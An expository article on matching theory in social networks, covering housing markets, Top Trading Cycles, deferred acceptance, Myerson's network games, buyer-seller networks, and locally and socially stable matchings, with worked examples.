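# Matching in social networks: how knowing only your neighbours limits who can receive which item

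## Exchange without money when everyone can reach everyone

Matching theory is the branch of economics that studies who gets which indivisible item, or which partner, when people have preferences and prices don't decide the outcome. Its usual subjects are flats, school places, jobs and donor kidneys. Most of the theory assumes that every participant can deal with every other, which is often false in ordinary life. Suppose Mara and Jonas rent flats in the same city. Mara lives near the hospital and works at the harbour, while Jonas lives at the harbour and works in the hospital. Each would gladly take the other's flat, but they have no acquaintance in common and neither has heard that the other wants to move, so they don't swap. Research on matching in social networks studies cases like this, where the possible exchanges depend on who knows whom.

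To measure how much people lose by knowing only their neighbours, we need to know what they could achieve if everyone could reach everyone. Two procedures, one from 1962 and one from 1974, provide this benchmark. According to *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025), they are now used to assign school seats, medical residencies and social housing, and to organise kidney exchange and refugee resettlement.

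### The housing market and what to ask of it

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described the simplest exchange economy without money in 1974. Each agent owns one indivisible item, such as a house, and has no use for a second. Each agent ranks all the items, including their own. Economists call this a housing market, whatever the items are. An allocation gives each agent exactly one item, so four agents have 24 possible allocations. Unless stated otherwise, rankings are strict, meaning that no agent is indifferent between two items.

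An allocation is individually rational if nobody ends up with something worse than they started with. Some real institutions violate this condition. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2024) describes room lotteries at Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Harvard and other American universities, where a student who already has a room must either keep it or give it up to the pool and enter the draw. Since the draw can leave them with a worse room, some students keep rooms they would happily have traded.

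An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A blocking group is a set of agents who could trade the items they brought among themselves and make at least one member better off and none worse off. The strict core is the set of allocations with no blocking group. Every allocation in the strict core is individually rational, because a single agent counts as a group, and Pareto efficient, because the whole market also counts as one.

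It matters that only one member of a group has to gain for the group to object. Roth and Postlewaite (1977), in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, take up an example of Shapley and Scarf's with three traders, here P, Q and R. P would most like R's item and would settle for Q's. Q most wants P's. R most wants Q's, and failing that prefers to keep her own. Suppose that P and Q swap. P and R would both be better off if P got R's item and R got Q's, but this needs the cooperation of Q, who already has her favourite and gains nothing. If every member had to gain, no group could object to the swap. But after the swap, P holds the item R wants and R holds the item P wants, so the two will trade immediately. The looser condition for objecting excludes allocations that traders would undo in this way.

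The last property is strategy-proofness. Rankings are private, so an organiser has to ask agents for them, and agents may lie. A procedure is strategy-proof if reporting the truth is a best choice for each agent, whatever the others do.

### Top Trading Cycles

The mathematician David Gale suggested the Top Trading Cycles (TTC) procedure to Scarf during one of Scarf's early talks on the model. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite remaining item. Each agent in a cycle takes the item of the person they point to and leaves the market. The others point again, and this repeats until nobody is left. An agent who points to themselves forms a cycle alone and keeps their own item.

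Here is a market with four agents. The rankings stop at each agent's own item, because individual rationality makes everything below it irrelevant.

| Agent | Owns | Ranking | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b, then a | b |
| 2 | b | c, then b | c |
| 3 | c | a, then c | a |
| 4 | d | a, then d | d |

In the first round, agent 1 points to 2, 2 points to 3, and 3 points to 1. Agent 4 also points to 1, but nobody points to 4. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, so they trade and leave, each with their first choice. In the second round, agent 4 is alone and keeps d.

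There is always a cycle to trade. Because there are finitely many people, following the arrows from anyone eventually leads back to someone already visited, and that person and everyone visited since then form a cycle. The procedure therefore finishes in at most as many rounds as there are people.

Only agent 4 has a complaint. To get a, agent 4 needs a group that includes agent 1. Agent 1 will join only if she still gets b, which brings in agent 2. Agent 2 will join only for c, which brings in agent 3, and agent 3 will join only for a, so agent 4 cannot have it. In general, the members of the first cycle get their favourites by trading among themselves, so a blocking group that includes any of them must include them all and leave their trade unchanged. The members of the next cycle are in the same position for the items that remain. Roth and Postlewaite used this to prove that with strict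 rankings the strict core contains exactly one allocation, the one that TTC finds.

Prices can produce the same allocation, even though no money changes hands. In *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods* (1982), Roth gives all items that leave in the same round the same price, and items that leave earlier a higher price. Suppose a, b and c cost 2 and d costs 1. If each agent sells their own item and buys the best one they can afford, the result is the TTC allocation. Agent 4 is poor in this market because nobody wants d.

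The same paper proves that TTC is strategy-proof using two observations. First, an agent's report does not affect the cycles that form before that agent leaves, because a cycle depends only on its members' arrows. Second, a chain of arrows leading to an agent stays in place until that agent leaves, because each person in it points at the owner of a favourite item that is still there. An agent therefore loses nothing by waiting for the best remaining item. They either get it or see it go in a cycle that no report of theirs could have broken up, and they can still get any item they could have got before.

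Each agent can also be seen as choosing from a menu. Suppose the others first complete every cycle they can form without a given agent. Among those who remain, every path of arrows must lead to that agent, since otherwise it would loop and make another cycle. The agent can therefore have any remaining item by pointing at it. The agent's reported ranking determines which of these items they receive but not which items are available, so a false ranking cannot add to the menu. In the example, 2, 3 and 4 cannot form any cycle without 1, so 1 can pick from all four items. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can complete their trade without 4, so 4's menu contains only d. Charles Bird showed in 1984 that no group of agents can coordinate false reports so that one of them gains and none of them loses.

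Ma (1994), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Strict Core in a Market with Indivisibilities*, proved that when rankings are strict, TTC is the only procedure that is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof.

The four-agent example shows most of the reason. Suppose a procedure has the three properties. Individual rationality gives each of 1, 2 and 3 either their favourite or their own item. If 1 keeps a, then 3 cannot have it and keeps c, so 2 keeps b. Either all three trade or none does, and efficiency requires that they trade. Now suppose that 1 had a longer list, say b, then d, then a. If the procedure gave her anything worse than b, she could report the short list (b, then a) and get b, which strategy-proofness forbids. So she gets b, and 2 and 3 again have to receive their favourites. Lengthening the other lists one at a time does not change this outcome, and the same argument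 then applies to the remaining agents.

TTC is the only procedure with all three properties, so if it fails in some setting, the organiser has to give up one of them. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (2024) derives the same uniqueness from a weaker requirement on incentives, which rules out even more alternatives.

### Matching two sides

Employers and colleges, unlike houses, have preferences over whom they are matched with. For markets like theirs, the benchmark comes from Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. They called an assignment unstable if some applicant and some college who are not matched to each other would both rather be, because the two could then upset the assignment by themselves. A matching is stable if it has no such pair and nobody would prefer being unmatched.

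Their smallest case has two applicants, Ines and Omar, and two colleges, North and South, with one place each. Ines prefers North and Omar prefers South, but North prefers Omar and South prefers Ines. All of them would rather have their second choice than nothing. No assignment gives everyone their first choice, but two assignments are stable. If Ines goes to North and Omar to South, both applicants have their first choice and would turn down the other college. If Ines goes to South and Omar to North, both colleges have their first choice and would turn down the other applicant.

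Deferred Acceptance (DA) finds a stable matching in every such market. One side proposes in order of preference. Each member of the other side provisionally holds the best offer so far and rejects the rest, and those who are rejected propose to their next choice, until there are no more rejections. The procedure must end because nobody proposes to the same partner twice. The result is stable because, if applicants propose to colleges, an applicant who prefers another college to her own must already have been rejected by it in favour of someone it preferred, and since then it has only replaced applicants with ones it likes better.

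Ines and Omar have different first choices, so if they propose, the procedure stops after one round and both get the college they want most. It also stops after one round if the colleges propose, with each college getting its preferred applicant. Gale and Shapley proved that, in general, every proposer does at least as well as in any other stable matching.

Truth-telling is safe only for the proposing side. Suppose the applicants propose and North falsely declares Ines unacceptable. North rejects her, and she asks South. South is holding Omar but prefers Ines, so it drops Omar, who then asks North, giving North its first choice. If the colleges propose instead, Ines can gain by declaring South unacceptable. Each of these lies leaves only one stable matching, the one the liar wants, so no rule for choosing between the two original stable matchings can remove both incentives to lie. Roth (1982)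 showed in *The Economics of Matching* that, in general, no procedure that always produces a stable matching makes truth-telling safe for everyone.

People have disagreed about which side should propose. For decades, the American scheme that places medical graduates in hospitals used a procedure close to the hospital-proposing version. In the 1990s, critics complained that it favoured hospitals and gave students reasons to misreport their preferences. Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned it around the applicant-proposing version for the 1998 match. According to Sönmez, their computations suggested that the two versions lead to very similar results in that market, so the change probably improved confidence in the scheme more than it improved placements.

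Stability also depends on there being two sides. Gale and Shapley imagined four boys choosing roommates. Three of them form a circle in which each ranks the next first, and all three rank the fourth boy last. Whoever has to share with the fourth boy wants to move out, and one of the other two is always willing to take him in, so no pairing is stable.

Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, found that TTC and DA have a common basis. Earlier work had shown that DA is the only procedure in the two-sided market that is both stable and strategy-proof for the proposers. Ekici and Yenmez proved that TTC is likewise the only strategy-proof procedure in a housing market that no individual and no pair can object to, where a pair objects if swapping their original items would help one and not hurt the other. Together with strategy-proofness, these conditions guarantee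 an outcome in the strict core, so objections from larger groups are ruled out without a separate condition. It follows that no procedure can have all of these properties in a market that caps the length of a trading cycle, for example at two.

### What a network can take away

A social network is a graph whose points are agents and whose links show who knows whom. An agent's neighbours are the agents they are directly linked to. Links can be mutual, as between two friends who have each other's phone number, or directed, as on a platform where an account's posts reach its followers but theirs don't reach it. Both parties must agree to a swap, so mutual links suit swaps, while news can also travel along directed links.

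Such a graph can interfere with the benchmark at different points. It may restrict who can trade. If 1 and 3 in the example are strangers and items can pass only between neighbours, 3 cannot take a from 1, and the cycle breaks. Agents 1 and 2 will not swap with each other either, because 2 prefers b to a, so no items move. The crudest restriction splits the population into separate communities, each with its own housing market, as in *On the integration of Shapley-Scarf housing markets* (2020).

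The graph may instead restrict who can jointly reject an outcome. An organiser can still move items between strangers, but the members of a blocking group must find one another before they can object. This idea comes from Roger Myerson's work on cooperative games, in which agents can act together only if they share a communication channel. It has the opposite effect on the benchmark from a limit on trade, because fewer groups can object and so more allocations survive, including some bad ones. Suppose that the organiser leaves all four agents with what they brought. Only a group containing agents 1, 2 and 3 could do better. If every member of a group must know every other, and two of these three are strangers, the group cannot object even though all three dislike the outcome.

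Finally, the graph may restrict who hears of the market. *Mechanism Design for Housing Markets over Social Networks* (Kawasaki, Wada and colleagues, 2021) adds a moderator to the housing market, an organiser who owns nothing and can at first reach only some of the agents. The others hear of the market only if somebody passes the word on. Agents reached by an unbroken chain of invitations are called connected, and everyone else keeps their own item. If Mara and Jonas merely have not heard of each other, a citywide exchange office lets them swap once both are on its list, but it does not help them if they may not trade with strangers.

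When agents join by invitation, each one reports a ranking and a set of neighbours. Agents can omit neighbours but not invent them, so strategy-proofness must cover both parts of the report. The menu argument for TTC assumed that no agent can change who else is in the market. With invitations, an agent may be able to keep a rival out by not inviting them, so TTC is no longer strategy-proof when there are three or more agents.

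## Trade limited to pairs and to people who can communicate, 1970s to 2000s

In the earlier example, agents 1, 2 and 3 all got their first choice through a three-way exchange. Suppose they know one another but can trade only two at a time. In each pair, one agent would rather keep their own item than take the other's, so nobody trades.

In the 1970s economists worked on this problem mostly for divisible goods, such as grain or cloth. They also began to ask what happens when some people cannot deal with each other.

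### Trading two at a time

An allocation is pairwise optimal if no two people can trade so that one gains and the other doesn't lose. Feldman (1973), in *Bilateral Trading Processes, Pairwise Optimality, and Pareto Optimality*, studied people who keep meeting in pairs and trading whenever it helps them, until they reach such an allocation. Whether this allocation is also Pareto efficient depends on who ends up holding what.

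Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, give an example with three traders and three goods, here called apples, bread and cheese. Trader 1 holds one unit each of apples and bread, trader 2 of bread and cheese, and trader 3 of cheese and apples. Each trader values the first of their two goods at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and has no use for the good they lack. Trader 1 wants more apples, which only trader 3 can supply, but trader 3 wants cheese, which trader 1 doesn't have. The other two pairs can't trade for the same reason. But all three gain if trader 1 gives some bread to trader 2, trader 2 gives the same amount of cheese to trader 3, and trader 3 gives the same amount of apples to trader 1, because each gives up something they value at 1 per unit for something they value at 2.

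If each trader also has some coins, which all three value at 1 each, trader 1 can buy apples from trader 3 at 1.5 coins per unit. Both gain, because a unit is worth 2 coins to trader 1 and only 1 to trader 3. Trader 2 buys bread from trader 1 at the same price, and trader 3 buys cheese from trader 2. Everyone receives as many coins as they spend, so the three purchases achieve the same result as the three-way exchange. Feldman's theorem generalizes this result. If everyone holds some of a good that people want, an allocation that is pairwise optimal is also Pareto efficient.

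This is because such a good creates prices. When no pair has anything left to gain, everyone who holds apples must put the same value in coins on a little more or less of them, since otherwise one would sell to another. That value is the price of apples. People without apples value them at no more than this price, or they would buy some. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of a good is worth less to people the more of it they have. Under this assumption, each person in a larger exchange gains at most the price of what they receive and loses at least the price of what they give up, measured in coins. Whatever one person receives, another gives up, so the total gain cannot exceed zero, and nobody can gain unless somebody loses.

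The guarantee holds only if everyone still has some money when trading stops. Goldman and Starr show that if groups of up to t people can trade, it is enough for all but t − 2 people to have money, so with three-way trades one person can be without it. A single trader who holds some of every good can also take the place of money, a result they credit to Trout Rader. Adding more traders of the same types doesn't help, however. In the example without coins, having two traders of each type still leaves everyone stuck.

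These results assume that any two people can meet. Suppose instead that 1 and 3 are strangers who both know 2. With coins, the sales of bread and cheese still go ahead, but apples reach 1 only if 2, who has no use for them, buys them to resell. Money removes the need for each side to want what the other has, but people who can't meet still need a middleman to trade.

### Groups that can communicate

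Myerson's 1977 model starts from a cooperative game, in which each group S has a worth v(S), the amount of money its members can earn together and share as they like. As Jackson (2003), in *Allocation Rules for Network Games*, explains, a group can function only if its members can all reach one another through communication links inside the group. Two members need not be neighbours, because a chain of other members between them is enough. A group that fails this test falls into connected pieces T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, and its worth under the network g is the sum of what the pieces earn separately:

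v_g(S) = v(T₁) + v(T₂) + … + v(Tₖ)

*Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson, 2003) includes a game in which one player alone earns 0, any two earn 60, and all three earn 72. Suppose players 1 and 2 are linked, and 2 and 3, but not 1 and 3. Without player 2, players 1 and 3 can only act alone, so as a pair they earn 0 instead of 60. The other groups earn the same as before, including the group of all three, which is connected through player 2.

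To divide the money, Myerson adapted a rule of Lloyd Shapley's. Let the players arrive one by one, pay each the amount that their arrival adds, and take the average over all orders of arrival. In this network player 2 adds nothing when arriving first, 60 when arriving second, and 72 when arriving last, since 1 and 3 earn nothing until 2 connects them. The average is 44. The same calculation for other networks gives these shares:

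| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 only | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 14 | 44 | 14 | 72 |
| All three | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Under Myerson's rule, each new link benefits the two players it joins by the same amount. Adding the link between players 2 and 3 raises each of their payoffs by 14, and then adding the link between players 1 and 3 raises each of theirs by 10. Myerson proved that no other rule has this property and also divides the whole worth of each connected group among its members.

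The table also shows why people might keep a network small. If only players 1 and 2 are linked, player 2 could go from 30 to 44 by linking to 3. But then 1 and 3 would each gain by linking to each other, leaving 2 with 24. Aumann and Myerson conclude that 1 and 2 will quickly agree to take 30 each and leave 3 out, even though this wastes 12. Offering 3 a token share doesn't help, because once 3 joins the negotiations, 1 and 2 cannot ensure that 3 gets only that share.

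How much a connector earns depends on whether there is another. In a four-player example from the lecture slides *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, a connected group of two or more earns the square of its size, and players 2 and 3 can reach each other only through 1 or 4. Players 2 and 3 earn nothing without a connector, so player 1 adds 9 by joining them. If 4 is already there, 1 adds only 16 − 9 = 7. Jackson objects that Myerson's rule overlooks players who could have been connectors if the links had been different. Suppose three players are linked in a line, with 2 in the middle, and any connected group of two or three earns 1. Player 2 gets 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, although any of them could have filled the middle position just as well. That seems fair if the network is fixed, but if the players can still rearrange their links, it is hard to see why 2 should get four times as much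 as each of the others.

### The disadvantaged middleman

Myerson's rule favours the player in the middle, but the strict core does not always do so when only connected groups can object. Ehud Kalai, Andrew Postlewaite and John Roberts showed in *Barriers to trade and disadvantageous middlemen* (1978) that in an exchange economy, a trader who is the only link between two others can be worse off than if those two could deal directly.

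A made-up market shows how this can happen. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can make one of five deals. Any two of them can trade and leave the third with nothing, or all three can trade in one of two ways, called X and Y. Nobody can pay anyone else to accept a worse deal. Each agent prefers any deal they take part in to getting nothing, and they rank the deals as follows.

| Agent | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
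|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | trade with 3 | X | trade with 2 |
| 2 | trade with 1 | Y | X | trade with 3 |
| 3 | trade with 2 | trade with 1 | X | Y |

If everyone can deal with everyone else, another trade undoes each two-person trade, as in Gale and Shapley's roommates example. Agent 1 would leave 2 for 3, 3 would leave 1 for 2, and 2 would leave 3 for 1. X fails because 1 and 3 both prefer trading with each other. Only Y remains, and 2 gets its second choice.

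Now suppose that 1 and 3 can deal only through 2. X is now stable, because 1 prefers it to trading with 2, 2 prefers it to trading with 3, and a move to Y would hurt 3. Agent 2 may therefore end up with its third choice, which could not happen when 1 could threaten to trade directly with 3. Agent 2 may also do better than before, because a trade between 1 and 2 is now stable too. Y remains stable as well, so 2 may lose from being in the middle but will not necessarily do so.

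If three traders can pay one another freely, the middle agent, 2, cannot lose when the link between 1 and 3 is cut. While 1 and 3 can earn v(13) by themselves, they will reject any division that gives them less, so 2 can get at most v(123) − v(13). Cutting their link removes this limit and changes nothing else, so every division that becomes stable gives 2 more than any division that was stable before. Suppose that all three together earn 72 and each pair can earn 40. Agent 2 gets between 8 and 32 with every link in place, and between 8 and 72 without the link between 1 and 3. The middle agent also cannot lose in a housing market with three owners and strict rankings, as checking the six possible allocations shows. With three traders, the middle agent can therefore lose only if the traders cannot freely compensate one another and their possible deals are more varied than exchanges of one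 house each.

Later models often allow payments and assume that middlemen make trade cheaper. Atay, Bahel and Solymosi (2021) study a market where a buyer and a seller can trade directly or, at lower cost, through a middleman, who can serve many pairs. They prove that such a market always has a division of the gains that no group could improve on by trading only among its own members.

### Buyers and sellers who trade only along links

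In *A Theory of Buyer-Seller Networks*, Kranton and Minehart (2001) study markets with money where buyers can get a good only from sellers they are linked to. A link might be a personal relationship or equipment made for that customer. Each seller has one unit and each buyer wants one. Only the buyer knows what the good is worth to them.

The links limit who can be served at the same time. A group of buyers can all get goods only if every subgroup of k buyers has links to at least k sellers between them, a result known as the marriage theorem. One of Kranton and Minehart's examples, with numbers added here, has three sellers, A, B and C, and five buyers. The last column shows what changes if buyer 2 also gets to know seller B.

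| Buyer | Value of the good | Linked to | Pays | Pays once 2 also knows B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | A | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | A | no purchase | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | B and C | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | B | 10 | no purchase |
| 5 | 10 | C | no purchase | no purchase |

Buyers 1 and 2 are linked only to the same seller, so they cannot both buy. With these links, the highest possible total value is 100, reached when buyers 1, 3 and 4 get the goods. If everyone knew everyone, buyers 1, 2 and 3 would get them, for a total of 120.

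Kranton and Minehart model competition as an auction that all sellers run at once, with a common price that rises as buyers choose when to drop out. As soon as the buyers still bidding for some set of sellers can all get a good from them, those sellers sell at the current price. In the example, buyer 5 drops out at 10, leaving 3 and 4 as the only bidders for B and C, so they buy at that price. Buyers 1 and 2 keep bidding for A until 2 drops out at 40.

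They prove that buyers do best to stay in until the price reaches their true value. The goods then go to the buyers who value them most, as far as the links permit, and no linked buyer and seller could do better by making a separate deal. Each buyer who gets a good pays the value of the next-best buyer, who would have got a good in their place. Competition is therefore efficient among linked people, but it cannot recover the 20 lost because of the missing link.

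One new link also affects people far from it. In the last column, buyer 1 saves 20 without doing anything, because 2 can now buy elsewhere, while 4 loses the good to 2. Seller A's price falls by half, so A would be better off without the link between 2 and B. In an earlier paper, *Competition for Goods in Buyer-Seller Networks* (2000), Kranton and Minehart trace such effects along chains of links. They describe the effect on 1 as freeing supply and the effect on 4 as stealing it.

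A network can avoid losses without linking every buyer to every seller. In this market of five buyers and three sellers, each seller needs links to three buyers to ensure that the three buyers with the highest values can always buy, whoever they are. If a seller had only two links, the other three buyers would share two sellers, so they could not all buy if they had the highest values. Nine links are enough, compared with fifteen if everyone were linked. For example, three buyers can each be linked to a different seller, and the other two buyers to all three sellers. With B buyers and S sellers, each seller needs B − S + 1 links. The placement of the links matters as much as their number, since nine badly placed links can leave two high-value buyers with the same single seller.

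Buyers may even build an efficient network themselves if each link costs them something and they choose links before learning how much they value the good. Because of the auction prices, a buyer who drops a link loses exactly as much as the whole market does. In the table, without the link to C, buyer 3 would have to outbid buyer 4 for B's good and pay 20 instead of 10. The market would also lose 10, since C's good would go to buyer 5 instead of buyer 4. So no buyer gains by deviating from an efficient set of links, and if links are cheap enough, every equilibrium is efficient. This depends on buyers receiving the full value that their links add. If they have to share it with sellers, they will build too few links.

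Sellers who have to pay for their capacity may invest too little, because the price they receive can be lower than the value their unit adds. With five buyers and three well-linked sellers, each seller receives a price equal to the fourth-highest buyer value, while the third seller's unit adds the third-highest value to the total gains from trade. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 60, these average 20 and 30. A third unit of capacity that costs 25 is then worth building, but the third seller would lose money on it on average. A market with no links and no investment is also always an equilibrium, because buyers don't pay for links to sellers who have not invested, and sellers don't invest without linked buyers.

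Kranton and Minehart find signs of both outcomes in studies of industry. French engineering firms kept their orders at 10 to 15 per cent of a subcontractor's sales, enough to matter to the subcontractor but not enough to ruin it if that customer's demand fell. But researchers found that small firms in many developing countries sometimes failed to coordinate. These cases fit the theory, though they don't test it against other explanations, such as a wish to avoid depending on one partner.

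## Jobs heard of through friends, and matches that only acquaintances can upset, from 2009

Kranton and Minehart's buyers know from the start which sellers they can deal with, but people looking for work often hear of a vacancy only when a friend mentions it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter found that 65 per cent of managerial workers had got their jobs through social contacts, and a 1951 study of textile workers put the share above 60 per cent. In *Social Networks and Stable Matchings in the Job Market*, Arcaute and Vassilvitskii (2009) modelled the extreme case, in which workers can apply only to firms that employ a friend of theirs.

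### Vacancies that only friends hear of

In the model, all firms have the same number of jobs, and there are as many jobs as workers. A worker and a firm block a matching if she prefers the firm to her current job and the firm either has a vacancy or prefers her to its worst employee. A matching is locally stable if no worker blocks it with a firm that employs one of her friends. Every stable matching is therefore locally stable. The matching in which nobody has a job is also locally stable, because no firm employs anyone's friend.

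Arcaute and Vassilvitskii mostly assume that all workers rank the firms alike and all firms rank the workers alike. Without a network, this leaves only one stable matching, with the best workers at the best firm, the next best at the next firm, and so on. With a network, many matchings can be locally stable. Suppose three firms have one job each and rank three workers in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo. Ada knows the other two, but Ben and Cleo are strangers. If all three workers have jobs, Ada must be at the top firm, since otherwise a friend of hers would be there and she could take the job. Ben and Cleo can hold the other two jobs in either order. If Cleo has the better one, Ben could take it from her, but he never hears of it because he doesn't know her. If the best of ten workers knows everyone and the others know only her, there are 9! = 362,880 locally stable ways to fill the jobs at ten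 firms with one job each.

John Conway proved that if each worker picks the better of her jobs in two ordinary stable matchings, the result is another stable matching. This is why DA can find a stable matching that all workers like best. The theorem fails in this example because Ben and Cleo would both pick the second firm, which has only one job.

DA also has to change, because it starts with nobody matched and lets workers apply to any firm. Arcaute and Vassilvitskii's variant starts from an existing matching. In each round, one randomly chosen worker applies to every firm that employs a friend of hers and that she prefers to her own. She moves to her favourite of the firms that would accept her, and if that firm was full, its worst employee loses his job.

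The starting point now affects the result. Suppose four workers, ranked from 1 (best) to 4, all know one another, and two firms, X and Y, have two jobs each. Everyone prefers X. If 1 and 2 start at X, nobody ever moves. If 3 and 4 start there instead, with 1 and 2 at Y, worker 1 moves to X and takes 4's job. If 2 moves next, he takes 3's job, and Y has no staff left. Workers 3 and 4 then stay unemployed while Y has two vacancies, because nobody works there to tell them. But if 4 looks for work before 2 moves, he hears from 2 about the vacancy at Y and takes it. When 2 later takes 3's job at X, 4 can tell 3 about the other vacancy at Y, and all four end up with jobs. Workers 2 and 4 are equally likely to look first, so Y loses all its staff half the time, even though all four workers know one another.

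If everyone shares the same rankings, the procedure always settles down. The best firm that has any staff loses an employee only when it hires a better one, so its workforce eventually stops changing. The same then applies to the next-best firm, and so on.

Arcaute and Vassilvitskii also ask how much harm a badly chosen starting point can do. Suppose that someone who knows the network, but not how the firms rank the workers, hands out the first jobs. He can pair off friends and put one of each pair at a good firm and the other at a worse one. If the better worker happens to be at the worse firm, she may take her friend's job and leave her old firm empty. Let each firm have k jobs, let nobody have more than Δ friends, and let m be the largest number of separate pairs of friends. The expected number of firms that lose all their staff is then at least

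⌊m / (2kΔ)⌋ × 1 / (2ᵏ · k! · (2Δ − 1)ᵏ)

For 1,000 workers who have at most three friends each and can all be paired off, this gives a lower limit on losses of about eight firms out of 1,000 if each firm has one job, but only 0.2 firms out of 500 if each has two.

Certain rankings of workers keep some firms in business from any starting point. If the highest-ranked workers are all strangers to one another, none of them ever becomes unemployed. Only another top worker could displace one of them, and she would have to hear of the firm from a friend who works there. Since top workers don't know each other, that friend ranks below both of them, and the firm would dismiss the friend first. With 100 such workers and two jobs per firm, at least 50 firms survive.

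In reality a firm that has lost its staff would advertise. Arcaute and Vassilvitskii say so themselves, and leave open what would happen then.

### Partners met one step at a time

Hoefer and Wagner (2012), in *Locally Stable Marriage with Strict Preferences*, put both sides of the market into the network and treat a match as a temporary link. Two people can match if they know each other, if they have a friend in common, or if one of them is a friend of the other's current partner. Somebody who leaves a partner for that partner's friend can then meet the new partner's friends, but may no longer be able to meet the old partner's.

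Alvin Roth and John Vande Vate showed that a two-sided market without a network reaches a stable matching with probability 1 if a randomly chosen blocking pair matches at each step. However, *Uncoordinated Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2010) proves that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the market.

With a network, the market may never reach a stable matching. Hoefer and Wagner's example has three people on each side, here called tenants 1, 2 and 3 and landlords A, B and C. Each tenant has a friend in common with one landlord, and the landlords all know one another.

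| Tenant | Has a friend in common with | Tenant's ranking | That landlord's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C, B, A | 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | B | A, C, B | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | C | B, A, C | 2, 3, 1 |

Two matchings are locally stable. One pairs 1 with B, 2 with C and 3 with A, and the other pairs 1 with C, 2 with A and 3 with B. If everyone starts alone, the market can reach neither. Everyone has a partner in both matchings, so the last pair to form must be two people who are still alone. Such people can meet only through a common friend, so the pair must be 1 and A, 2 and B, or 3 and C. Neither matching contains any of these pairs.

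Instead, the tenants keep moving. Suppose 1 is with A, 2 with C and 3 with B. Tenant 1 hears of B from A and moves there, since B likes 1 best, and 3 has to leave. A now has no tenant, hears of 2 from C, and wins 2 over. C then takes in 3. Everyone has a partner again, but 3 now hears of A from C. A likes 3 best, so the same sequence of moves starts over.

Hoefer and Wagner use this example to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a market that starts with everyone unmatched can reach any locally stable matching, even if nobody on one side knows anyone else on that side. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In some other markets a locally stable matching can be reached, but only after a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of people. If anyone can pair up with anyone,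 as in the roommates problem, it is NP-hard to decide whether a locally stable matching exists, whereas a fast method can decide whether an ordinary stable matching exists.

If the tenants don't know one another, but each remembers their previous landlord and can always return to them, some sequence of moves always leads to a locally stable matching. The number of steps grows no faster than the square of the number of tenants times the square of the number of landlords. Once no tenant who has a home can improve on it, the others look for homes one at a time. Each may push other tenants out along the way, but those tenants return to the landlords they remember when the searcher moves on. At the end of each search, every landlord who had a tenant has one at least as good, and one landlord has a better one, so there can be only a limited number of searches.

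The effect of memory depends on who remembers and what they remember. If only the landlords remember their last tenant, the problem is NP-hard again. It is also NP-hard if everyone on both sides remembers their best partner so far, because that partner may be permanently matched to someone else, which makes the memory useless. If people instead remember a random former partner in each round, a market that picks pairs at random reaches a locally stable matching with probability 1 in any network, though it may again take exponentially long.

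Hoefer's *Local Matching Dynamics in Social Networks* studies markets where both partners value their match equally, for example because they split the profit of a joint project. Locally stable matchings are easier to reach in these markets, because a new match breaks up only matches of lower value and the market therefore never returns to an earlier matching. With n people and m possible matches, some sequence of steps always leads to a locally stable matching, and its length grows no faster than n·m². But finding that sequence requires an overview of the whole network, and if pairs form at random, the market can still take exponentially long. This delay disappears if people recall random former partners, but not if they keep a short list of recent ones, because unimportant matches can push the one somebody needs off the list.

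### Matches between strangers

In Arcaute and Vassilvitskii's model, workers tell their friends about their firms, even though a friend may then take their job. Askalidis, Immorlica and Pountourakis (2013) doubt that people would do this. Their paper, *Socially Stable Matchings*, considers markets where an organiser, such as a dating site or a clearing house for hospital posts, proposes the matches. The organiser can match strangers, but two people can upset the result only if they already know each other. A matching is socially stable if no two people who know each other would both rather be matched together, and nobody would prefer being unmatched. *Socially stable matchings in the Hospitals/Residents problem* (Askalidis, Immorlica, Kwanashie, Manlove and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to doctors and hospitals.

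Suppose City and Valley are hospitals with one post each, and Eva and Dev are doctors. Dev will work only at City, while Eva prefers City to Valley. City prefers Eva to Dev, and Valley would take Eva. In the only stable matching, Eva goes to City, Dev has no post and Valley has no doctor. But if Eva and City don't know each other, the organiser can fill both posts instead of one by sending Dev to City and Eva to Valley. Eva and City would still rather have each other, but they can't arrange it.

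In an ordinary market the organiser has no such choice, because by a classical result, the rural hospitals theorem, every stable matching fills the same number of posts at each hospital and leaves the same doctors without a post. When only acquaintances can upset a matching, it can fill at most twice as many posts as a stable matching. Each pair in the larger matching must include somebody whom the stable matching also places, because otherwise both would be free and would block the stable matching.

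Finding the largest socially stable matching is NP-hard, even if nobody ranks more than three names. The proof uses a similarity between strangers and ties in the rankings. Doctors won't upset a matching to move to a hospital they rank equal to their own, or to one they don't know. Ties and strangers therefore both give the organiser more matchings to choose from, and finding the largest stable matching was already known to be hard when there are ties. The problem becomes easy if only a few pairs know each other, or if only a few don't.

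Both papers give a fast method that always reaches at least two-thirds of the largest possible size. In the terms of computer science, this is a 3/2 approximation. The first paper's version works as follows:

1. Each hospital moves all the doctors it knows to the top of its ranking, keeping their order, and leaves the strangers below them, also in order.
2. The doctors apply as in DA.
3. If a doctor ends up without a post, every hospital treats him from then on as if it knew him, and the doctors apply again. Each doctor gets this second chance once.

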